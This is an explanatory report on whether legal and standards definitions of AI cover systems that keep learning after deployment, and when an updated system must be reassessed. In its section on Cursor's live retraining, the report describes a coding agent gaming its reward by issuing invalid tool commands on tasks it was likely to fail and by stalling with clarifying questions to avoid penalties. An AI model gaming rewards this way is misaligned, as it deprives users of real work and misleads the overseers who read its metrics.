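# Whether legal definitions of AI cover systems that learn after deployment

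## What can change in an AI system after it is deployed?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin by defining an "AI system", because the definition determines which products they regulate. Many of these laws then require an assessment before anyone sells a product or puts it to use. The best-known definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries; the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation; and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched through 896 academic papers and over 80 policy and technical documents and traced most official definitions back to the OECD's work, which is why these definitions resemble one another.

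An AI product can behave quite differently a year after its assessment. Its developer may have retrained it, a customer may have rewritten its instructions, or the people it interacts with may have changed their habits. Lawyers must then decide whether the product meets the legal definition of AI and, as a separate question that is easily confused with the first, whether it is still the product that was assessed.

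### Weights, training and use

An AI system's model is the part that turns inputs into outputs. In most current systems, the model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights encode what the model can do.

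Using a network is separate from training it. During use, the network computes an output from a new input, and its weights do not change. Telling a chatbot that it gave a good answer does not change them either, as the news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn*.

Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained weights and their architecture (the layout of the network), and "system" should mean the model plus everything around it, including the interface for inputs and outputs. Courts have already had to make this distinction. In the Chinese AlienChat case, the court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The maker of the underlying model was not at fault, because the court found that components in the application had led the model to produce it.

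*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the normal sequence for language models as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers collect feedback from users, but they train the next version separately and evaluate it before replacing the current one. An evaluator's findings can hold for the model the public later uses because its weights are frozen.

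### Eight kinds of change

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. A language model scores each application against the job advertisement, and a recruiter sees the applicants in order of score. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system professionally. The tool is a high-risk AI system because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Before the first sale, the company assessed the tool with one set of weights, one set of written instructions and no connection to other software.

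Its rankings could later shift for any of these reasons:

| Kind of change | What changes | Who changes it | New weights? | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning | The weights, again and again during use | The provider, through an automatic process | Yes | Recruiters' choices of whom to interview keep adjusting the scoring |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a new version | The provider | Yes | The company retrains the model each year on recent applications |
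| Replacement of the underlying model | The whole model | The provider or its model supplier | Yes | The company moves to its supplier's latest language model |
| Third-party fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on a smaller set of data | The deployer or another firm | Yes | An employer trains the model on its own past hires |
| Edits to prompts or settings | Standing instructions, cut-off scores | The provider or the deployer | No | A new instruction gives recent experience more importance |
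| Retrieval and stored memory | Documents and notes that the model reads before it answers | The provider, the deployer, users, or the system automatically | No | Notes about a recruiter's earlier choices pile up |
| Newly connected tools | The data and actions within the system's reach | The provider or the deployer | No | An employer adds web search, and the tool looks applicants up |
| Changing environment | Nothing inside the system | Nobody in particular | No | Applicants start writing their applications with chatbots |

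Most providers of language models change the weights by releasing a new named version every few months. Fine-tuning by customers is less predictable, because training for one purpose can disturb unrelated abilities. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues collect examples in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Models fine-tuned for one field have lost skill in others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour have behaved badly in unrelated settings. Further training can also erode a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that tendency depends on the same weights as its other abilities.

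Text given to a model can change its behaviour just as visibly. Many products place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's input. CBS News reported that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, including one praising Adolf Hitler. xAI partly blamed an instruction in the system prompt not to worry about offending people "who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this instruction was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand, so outsiders relying on that history would not have known about the edit.

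Memory also works through text. Within one conversation, a model draws on everything said so far, but only until the session ends. A system with an external store can write notes there and read them weeks later. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such features as already in wide use, and they are growing more elaborate. In June 2026, the newsletter writer heeki described a ChatGPT feature called "dreaming", a background process that keeps condensing a user's past chats into a fresh summary. Researchers also use stored experience to improve AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps towards a goal using outside tools. *Learning on the Job* (2026) deals with agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen. The difference matters to overseers because someone can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern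 from the weights.

Some changes are small enough to go unnoticed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists revised thresholds, altered data pipelines, updates to supporting software and redesigned interfaces among the changes that can affect a system's outputs or how people should interpret them. Staff who have learned over months when to trust a system may keep trusting it in the same way after an update, and may be unable to explain why the same input now produces a different answer.

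Even if nobody changes a deployed system, its performance can decline because incoming data no longer resemble the training data, a problem engineers call drift. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes models at the manufacturer Bosch that predict when machines will need maintenance and had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Retraining from scratch on the full history was often impractical because the machines generate too much data. Methods that learned each new configuration while preserving performance on the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. A rule that discouraged all updates would therefore make some systems worse.

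### Retraining on live user feedback

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, continuously trains its Tab model on how programmers respond to its suggestions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes this training in unusual detail for a commercial product. The company uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program gives each action a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to favour actions that earn more.

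In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real formula also accounts for the length of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

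The calculation requires data on how users react to the model with its current weights, so every adjustment makes the existing data out of date. Cursor therefore released each new version to users almost immediately. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

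By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then releases the new version if a set of tests shows no serious decline. In a comparison on real users, edits made by an improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

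The account describes two problems. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since it was not penalized for those attempts. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. If this had continued, Composer would have made far fewer edits. The engineers noticed the pattern through monitoring and changed the reward.

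Each version of these models serves users for a few hours and does not change during that time, so a strict reader could call the practice very fast periodic retraining. The label makes little difference to an assessor, because a month-long review would cover a version of Composer that users had stopped receiving weeks earlier.

Leading general-purpose models do not appear to learn continually after deployment as of late 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not reached them. In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still treated it as a future development in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Around September, the newsletter Gradient Flow counted more than 20 startups built around some form of learning from use in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* It expected most early adoption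 to involve memories and revised instructions, with routine weight updates a harder step. These are outside observers, and developers disclose little about how often they update their models, so parts of this account could be out of date.

One likely reason for the delay is that weight updates need a lot of data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that every online-learning product shipped so far, such as Cursor's Tab, has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. A single employer's recruiters would make far too few decisions to train a model this way. Narrow industrial software has adopted continual learning sooner. In June 2026, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* in Automation World described a continual-learning feature from MVTec for factory vision systems whose surroundings change.

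### Scope and sameness

In product regulation, legislators usually define the product first, then the maker or an outside body assesses it, an authority approves it or the maker formally declares that it complies, and the maker monitors it in use. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system completes a conformity assessment before sale, affixes the CE marking to declare compliance, and then collects and analyses data on how the system performs (post-market monitoring).

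Testing a system before release works best if the system doesn't change afterward. Test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on models that update themselves, names the loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. Patel argues further that once models update daily, there will be no distinct point between training and deployment at which to run the checks. If so, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single check before release. The argument is strong for a product like Composer but much weaker for a model that its maker replaces twice a year.

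An update can affect whether a product legally counts as an AI system (scope) and whether it still counts as the product that passed its assessment (sameness). If the software company puts a new language model into its hiring tool, the tool is plainly still AI, but the old test results are for a different model. If the tool had instead started as a fixed formula in a spreadsheet, adding a language model could bring it under the law, even though nobody had needed to assess it before.

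Whether a law covers a product is a separate question from whether the product is still the same one that was assessed. A product outside the law's scope has no duties attached to it under that law, however much it learns. If a covered product has changed too much to count as the one assessed, the duties still apply, but the evidence of compliance is out of date and the provider may have to repeat the assessment. Under the AI Act, that depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification". The word "adaptiveness" in the OECD and EU definitions makes the two questions easier to confuse, because it describes a capacity to change during use and so looks like a rule about later changes.

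Even when all the facts are known, it can be hard to judge whether a changed system is still the same system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more older patients than the developers had planned for. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

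Ferrario suggests comparing what the system is for, what its provider has committed to (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and how well it meets those commitments. By that standard, the triage system has probably become a different one, unless the provider specified the changes beforehand and performance stayed within the agreed level. The proposal is a way of organising the argument, and Ferrario does not present it as a tested compliance procedure. The provider in the example has licensed the system to twelve healthcare institutions, and once one hospital's engineers have modified their copy, test results from that copy may no longer hold for the others. The proposal brings out this complication, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

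## Do legal definitions of AI include systems that keep learning?

The triage system in Ferrario's example would meet the main legal definitions of AI both before and after its retraining. Those definitions depend on whether a system works out from its input how to produce an output, and both versions do. Some definitions mention continued learning as an optional feature and others leave it out, so they cover systems whether or not they keep learning after release. The difficult cases are very simple statistical systems, which may not count as AI, and machinery, where stricter treatment under one EU law depends on something close to continued learning.

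### The OECD definition and its descendants

OECD countries adopted their first definition of AI in May 2019, in a recommendation on AI principles, and approved a revised one in November 2023. The EU used most of the revised text but kept one phrase from the 2019 version.

| Part of the definition | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
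| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

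In *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, the OECD gave two examples of adaptiveness: recommender systems that adjust to a person's preferences and voice recognition systems that adjust to a user's voice. It called these an important group of AI systems, which implies that other AI systems do not adapt.

According to the same post, the OECD dropped "operate with varying levels" because readers might have thought the phrase described a single system whose autonomy and adaptiveness change over time. The OECD meant only that systems differ from one another. The revised sentence therefore classifies systems by type and sets no limit on how far a particular system may move from its original behaviour. The EU kept the older phrase for autonomy in the AI Act, so the reading the OECD wanted to rule out is still grammatically possible there.

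According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a summary of its March 2024 explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024), adaptiveness usually concerns machine-learning systems that can "continue to evolve their models after initial development". Developers may train a system once, periodically or continually, and further training may give it abilities they did not foresee.

The post also acknowledges that later adaptation may invalidate assurances about safety and performance given at deployment. Vouching for an adaptive system is much harder than vouching for a fixed one, because the assessor would have to cover all future versions under all possible future data. A hiring tool that retrains every night goes through 365 versions in a year, which depend on choices that recruiters have not yet made. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, for instance to keep bias out of a system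 that an assessor has certified as fair. Cursor runs similar tests before each release of Composer, although they check for declines in the coding product. The OECD left any rules about adaptation to national legislators.

Sun and colleagues trace the OECD's wording back further, to the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. An OECD expert group adapted that description in 2019, and its version spread to ISO/IEC 22989, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The OECD later revised its definition with the EU's draft in mind, and the EU then moved its final text closer to the OECD's.

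Sun and colleagues kept 37 of 896 academic records for their final review. In these and the official documents, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings. By 2024 it described a model as a component that makes inferences and whose parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". The OECD therefore treats fixed models as the norm and adaptiveness as an exception. Sun and colleagues argue that the successive revisions blurred the boundary between model and system, which causes few problems in a voluntary text but more in a law that assigns duties to the makers of each.

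### Adaptiveness as an option

Under the EU definition in Article 3 of the AI Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness". In recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators add that adaptiveness "refers to self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The word "may" could have caused trouble, because it could mean either that some AI systems adapt and others do not, or that every AI system must at least be able to adapt.

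Under paragraphs 22 and 23 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025), a system does not have to be capable of self-learning after deployment to count as AI. The Commission does require some independence from human involvement and the capacity to infer how to generate outputs.

In paragraph 10, the Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and says that an element of the definition need not be present in both. It reads "infers how to generate outputs" as including deriving a model from data during the building phase, so a language model with frozen weights qualifies because of the learning it did before release. A system released almost untrained that learns mainly during use should qualify too, because the Commission says that deriving models from data belongs primarily, but not only,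 to the building phase.

At a German conference on law and technology, Mücke and Hubert (2025) applied each element of the definition to YOLO, a family of neural networks that detect objects in images. They marked adaptiveness as absent because developers had trained the example system once, offline. The Commission reads the definition as not requiring adaptiveness, and its guidelines list image classifiers among their examples of AI systems.

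The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The court is unlikely to require adaptiveness, because most current language models would then fall outside a law that has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Legislators also kept the definition of an AI system when they recently amended the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies.

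The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act. The hiring tool is subject to requirements because of what it is used for, and after the 2026 amendments the main ones apply from 2 December 2027. Continued learning does not by itself make a system high-risk.

### What counts as self-learning?

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) states that people often use "self-learning" and "continuous learning" interchangeably, although the terms have distinct meanings. The AI Act's definition uses neither term, and recital 12 does not specify which kinds of change it means. The Commission's guidelines partly clarify this by stating that a system may give different results for the same inputs after adapting.

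Learning from a prompt is better seen as ordinary use than as adaptiveness. Suppose a recruiter pastes three strong applications into a conversation with the hiring tool and asks it to score a fourth. The model picks up the pattern from the three examples, but only for that conversation. The whole conversation is better treated as the input, since the model processes all of it each time and the OECD lists user prompts among a system's inputs. On that view, the same input still leads to the same behaviour. The examples change the result for a given input only if the fourth application alone counts as the input.

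Stored memory is harder to classify. If the tool keeps notes on a recruiter's past choices, it may rank the same applicants differently in June than in January, even though the recruiter has typed nothing new. Recital 12 refers to a change in the system, which could include a change in the notes because they are part of the system. The OECD's examples also support a broad reading, because a recommender can adjust to someone by using a longer viewing history, with its weights unchanged. But the OECD's explanation refers to systems that evolve their models, and the Commission refers to patterns "beyond what it was initially trained on", which both suggest a narrower reading. Few people would call an electronic address book self-learning, although it also stores information.

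The broad reading is most convincing when the system chooses what to store and then acts on it. An employer who uploads a new hiring policy deliberately changes the tool's behaviour, so that change is not self-learning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses accumulated memory together with continuously learning systems, as a gradual change that happens without separate retraining. It leaves open whether a provider could describe such a change in advance as a series of planned changes.

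Most updates from providers don't count as self-learning for the same reason. If the software company retrains its model each year, tests it and releases a new version, the company has changed the tool. Cursor's update cycle for Composer is closer to self-learning because it is largely automatic. Engineers still choose the reward and the tests, but they would do that for almost any system that learns continuously.

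None of this affects whether the AI Act covers these products, since adaptiveness is optional. It can matter under other rules that treat learning systems differently. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* reports that a United Nations working party on vehicle safety reached a preliminary consensus in 2021 that regulators should not allow self-learning or continuous learning. If such a ban defined "self-learning" broadly, it could prohibit a car from storing driver preferences, while a narrow definition would prohibit only retraining on the road.

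In a smaller example, the 2026 amendments now require outside bodies that want to assess high-risk AI systems to apply for authorisation by type of technology, and one code covers machine-learning systems that "learn from their environment". The phrase does not specify when the learning happens. The Commission's guidelines mention a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error, but the maker of such an arm could stop it learning before sale. Agents and systems built on generative AI each have their own code, so a chatbot with a growing memory would not fall under the learning code.

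### A formula refitted every night

The Commission's guidelines reintroduce adaptiveness indirectly. Under paragraph 41, some systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" still fall outside the definition because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". Paragraph 42 mentions linear and logistic regression, two statistical methods much older than modern AI. The Commission considers long-established use a sign that a system does only "basic data processing".

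Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a simpler hiring tool predicts whether a recruiter will invite an applicant to an interview, from the applicant's years of experience *e* and test score *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = −4 + 0.3*e* + 0.05*t*

A computer calculated the three numbers in *z* from recruiters' past decisions. An applicant with five years of experience and a test score of 60 gets *z* = −4 + 1.5 + 3 = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.62. The tool recommends an interview whenever *p* is above 0.5, so it recommends one for this applicant.

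Each night, the program recalculates the numbers from all decisions so far. Over several months, recruiters invite more people who are new to the field, and the weight on experience falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The same applicant now gets *z* = −4 + 0.5 + 3 = −0.5 and *p* of about 0.38, so the tool recommends rejection. The same input produces the opposite recommendation even though nobody has released an update, which matches the Commission's description of adaptiveness.

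The guidelines can be read either way on whether this tool is AI. Paragraph 49 excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", but the examples that follow, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are cruder than the hiring formula. Paragraph 42 can be read as excluding regression itself, or only software that speeds up methods such as regression. Its stated reason refers to "those models", which favours the first reading, but its heading and the examples after it concern software that improves optimisation, such as a program that speeds up weather simulations.

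Other passages support including the tool. Paragraph 45 allows self-adjusting systems to be excluded when the adjustments improve computing performance, but the nightly refit changes how the tool decides. Paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, whereas this tool learns its numbers from labelled examples. The Commission counts that kind of learning among AI techniques, and it gives suggesting a candidate to hire as an example of a recommendation.

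The nightly version is probably an AI system. The stronger argument is that under recital 12, the definition should exclude systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and no person chose the value 0.3. The same argument applies to a formula that the company calculated once and never changed, so the Act probably covers the fixed version too, even if paragraph 42 suggests otherwise.

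A provider that relied on the guidelines could instead conclude that the Act covers the nightly version but not the fixed formula. Switching on the overnight job would then bring the product under the Act and, because hiring is a high-risk use, require a conformity assessment. Switching the job off might not reverse this, since the definition doesn't require every element to be present in both phases. The guidelines call for judging each system on its specific architecture and functions, which in this case would require legal advice.

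### Definitions in other laws

Legislators elsewhere have borrowed from different versions of the OECD text. The US Congress put its definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (now 15 U.S.C. § 9401). California adopted a common definition for several of its statutes in 2024. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI the same year and has amended it since, so the table gives the 2024 wording. Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025. South Korea's framework act on AI took effect in January 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024.

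| Law | Core of the definition | Mentions autonomy? | Mentions adaptiveness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law (15 USC 9401) | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, using models formed by automated analysis | No | No |
| California | An engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Yes | No |
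| Colorado (2024 wording) | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | No | No |
| Texas | Almost the same as Colorado's | No | No |
| South Korea | An AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions for given objectives | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Almost the same as the OECD's 2023 text | Yes | Yes |

The federal definition predates the OECD's revision and closely resembles the 2019 texts. It describes systems that perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models and use the models to form options, which comes almost directly from the OECD expert group's description. The three states use the newer language of inference but omit adaptiveness. This omission does not exclude systems that keep learning, because they still infer outputs after they learn.

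South Korea's wording leaves the most room for argument. It describes AI systems as having various levels of autonomy and adaptiveness, without the EU's "may", so a company could claim that its frozen model has no adaptiveness and falls outside the definition. The argument is weak because "various levels" can include a very low one, and because this reading would exclude most of the generative AI products that the same act regulates.

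### "Self-evolving" machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers products from garden equipment to industrial robots and applies from 20 January 2027. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must always assess the conformity of products in six categories. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The sixth, which slides from the German engineering association VDMA reproduce in full, is machinery with such systems built in, if those systems have not been sold separately.

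One example is a table saw with a camera that stops the blade when a hand comes too close. The manufacturer trained the camera's neural network and froze its weights before sale. The network is plainly AI under the AI Act, but whether its behaviour is "self-evolving" is disputed.

Two sets of German-language slides interpret the categories narrowly. The Austrian trade association Metalltechnische Industrie, in *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), cites recital 55 of the regulation to say that fully trained AI does not belong in them. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also excludes systems that cannot learn or evolve and systems programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. On this reading, the saw is outside the two categories, and its manufacturer may be able to assess it without an outside body.

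The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the regulation broadly. It argues that the regulation applies to a system's capability, regardless of when the learning took place, and that a frozen network's behaviour still evolved during training. A network may also respond unpredictably to situations its developers never tested. Intertek notes that only a small subset of AI products keep updating their parameters during operation, so the narrow reading would leave the two categories almost empty.

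The narrow reading fits the wording better. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. Intertek's point about unpredictability is a good reason to test frozen networks carefully, but it does not explain what "self-evolving" adds. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, since manufacturers pay for outside assessments and testing companies sell them.

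The narrow reading would still leave borderline forms of learning unresolved. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, counts changes to prompts and reward code as self-evolution, as well as changes to weights. It also points out that robot safety standards assume fixed behaviour and offer no clear way to recertify a machine as it evolves. An outside body could therefore have to assess a learning robot without an established method.

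In September 2025, industry associations published a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. They argued that disagreement over which products fall into the two categories could affect the basic design of a machine, and asked for a delay of at least 24 months after official guidance had settled what the categories mean. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, lists the signatories as European associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials handling.

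Official guidance has not yet addressed the central question. In their *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), notified bodies (the authorised assessment bodies) agreed that for the sixth category they will assess only the embedded system, not the whole machine, but they did not define "self-evolving". According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), AI would be a main focus of the official guide, which would not be binding. In November 2026 the expert group approved four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. IBF Solutions reported in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

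The Digital Omnibus left the disputed phrase unchanged but moved machinery to another part of the AI Act, so most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The meaning of "self-evolving" may determine which machines the new requirements cover. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if that product needs an outside assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the saw's camera could be exempt from both the outside assessment and the new AI requirements, even though someone could lose a hand if it failed. The saw's manufacturer has to choose an assessment route by 20 January 2027, possibly before the chapter on AI appears.

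## How do ISO and European standards describe learning in use?

When a law leaves a term such as "self-evolving" undefined, manufacturers often turn to technical standards. The basic vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in July 2022. It defines learning during use more precisely than the AI Act does, but as a separate term that its definition of an AI system does not use. European standards bodies are also writing standards for the AI Act. The first took effect in October 2026 and combines the Act's terms with ISO's.

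### Continuous learning as a separate term

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022, title shortened) is a 60-page document of terms and concepts that sets no requirements for products. Committees use it when writing other standards, and companies can use it in contracts and technical documents.

The standard defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The reference to human-defined objectives matches the OECD's 2019 wording, and neither definition mentions adaptiveness.

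Continuous learning, also called continual or lifelong learning, is defined a few entries later as "incremental training of an AI system" that happens "on an ongoing basis during the operation phase". On this wording, the product is already an AI system when the learning takes place, so the learning cannot affect whether it counts as one.

The term is narrower than the AI Act's "adaptiveness". ISO defines training a machine-learning model as determining or improving its parameters, so a system that only stores notes and rereads them is not learning continuously in this sense. *AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets the Act's word much more broadly, to include accumulated memory and even what a model picks up from a single conversation. The table compares the two terms for the hiring tool.

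| Change in the hiring tool | Nearest term in ISO/IEC 22989 | "Adaptiveness" under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' choices adjust the weights every night | Continuous learning | Yes |
| The company retrains the model once a year | Retraining | Probably not |
| An employer trains the model on its own past hires | Transfer learning | Probably not |
| Notes about a recruiter's choices pile up | None | Disputed |
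| The company rewrites the standing instructions | None | No |

ISO's term is useful because an engineer can check whether it applies to a system by testing whether the system's parameters change during operation. Its weakness is that it leaves out changes in behaviour that come from stored notes or new instructions.

### Life-cycle stages and automation levels

ISO/IEC 22989 divides the life of an AI system into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Validation means checking that a system is suitable for its intended use. Including continuous validation as a separate stage implies that one check before release may not be enough. For the hiring tool, continuous validation could mean testing accuracy and fairness on new applications every month instead of relying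 on results from before the first sale.

The standard gives little detail on how to do this, covering continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement in less than a page in total. An annex does match the stages to the OECD's description of the life cycle, which helps companies that work with both sets of documents.

Clause 5.13 contains a table of automation levels, which rank systems by how much they do without outside intervention. At level 5, full automation, a system can carry out its whole task alone. The standard reserves the term "autonomy" for the level above that, where a system is capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. It calls all the lower levels "heteronomous", meaning that the system operates under some outside constraint.

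A system can learn continuously without being autonomous in this sense. The hiring tool may adjust its weights every night, but its goal is still to rank applicants for jobs that employers advertise. If recruiters make all the decisions, it is also low on the automation scale. A fully automated system could run for years with frozen weights.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* equates what it calls full autonomy with level 5 and dismisses the level above as science fiction. That dismissal may be too confident, because agents already choose intermediate goals and the ISO definition gives no test for when a new intermediate goal becomes a change of goal.

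### The draft amendment on generative AI

The 2022 edition predates the spread of chatbots, and ISO and IEC are updating it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft of Amendment 1, adds terms for generative AI, large language models and foundation models (models that developers can easily adapt to many tasks). National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025. The amendment is not yet in force, and a standards catalogue forecasts publication of the European version in March 2027.

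The draft defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system". The 2022 edition already defined a model, very broadly, as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something. Together, these definitions make the model a component of the system, as Sun and colleagues also propose. They do not specify whether a model is still the same model after its weights are updated, so a provider could not use them to decide whether a supplier's new version is a replacement or a revision.

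The amendment would partly fill the gap on memory. It defines a retrieval-augmented generation system as a generative AI system that also retrieves existing data to inform new content. A hiring tool that reads its notes about a recruiter before writing an assessment would fit this definition. However, the definition covers only reading stored data. A growing memory changes a system's behaviour because the system also writes to the store, and the draft has no term for this writing.

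None of the new definitions covers fine-tuning. The draft mentions it when explaining that retrieval can give a language model new data without fine-tuning or retraining, and refers readers to a later clause for more. The draft also adds no definition of agents, so the 2022 definition would remain. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This is broad enough to include a thermostat, and it doesn't mention planning or the use of outside software.

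### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

ISO standards are voluntary, and following ISO/IEC 22989 gives a company no legal protection under the AI Act. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, even though companies can be certified to it.

A European standard can gain legal effect in several steps. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it. Their experts prepare a draft, national members comment and vote, and the Commission assesses the result. If the Commission then cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, the standard becomes a harmonised standard that gives a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary.

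Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may use another standard or its own method, but must then show that this satisfies the law. Small companies in particular may find it cheaper to follow the harmonised standard.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

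*AI Agents Under EU Law* lists seven main standards in the programme. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | What a provider of a learning system needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Procedures for controlling changes |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | A way to identify risks that arise from adaptation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Records that show when behaviour changed |
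| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Tests of whether the system still performs well |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Protection against manipulated training data |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Methods for detecting new bias |
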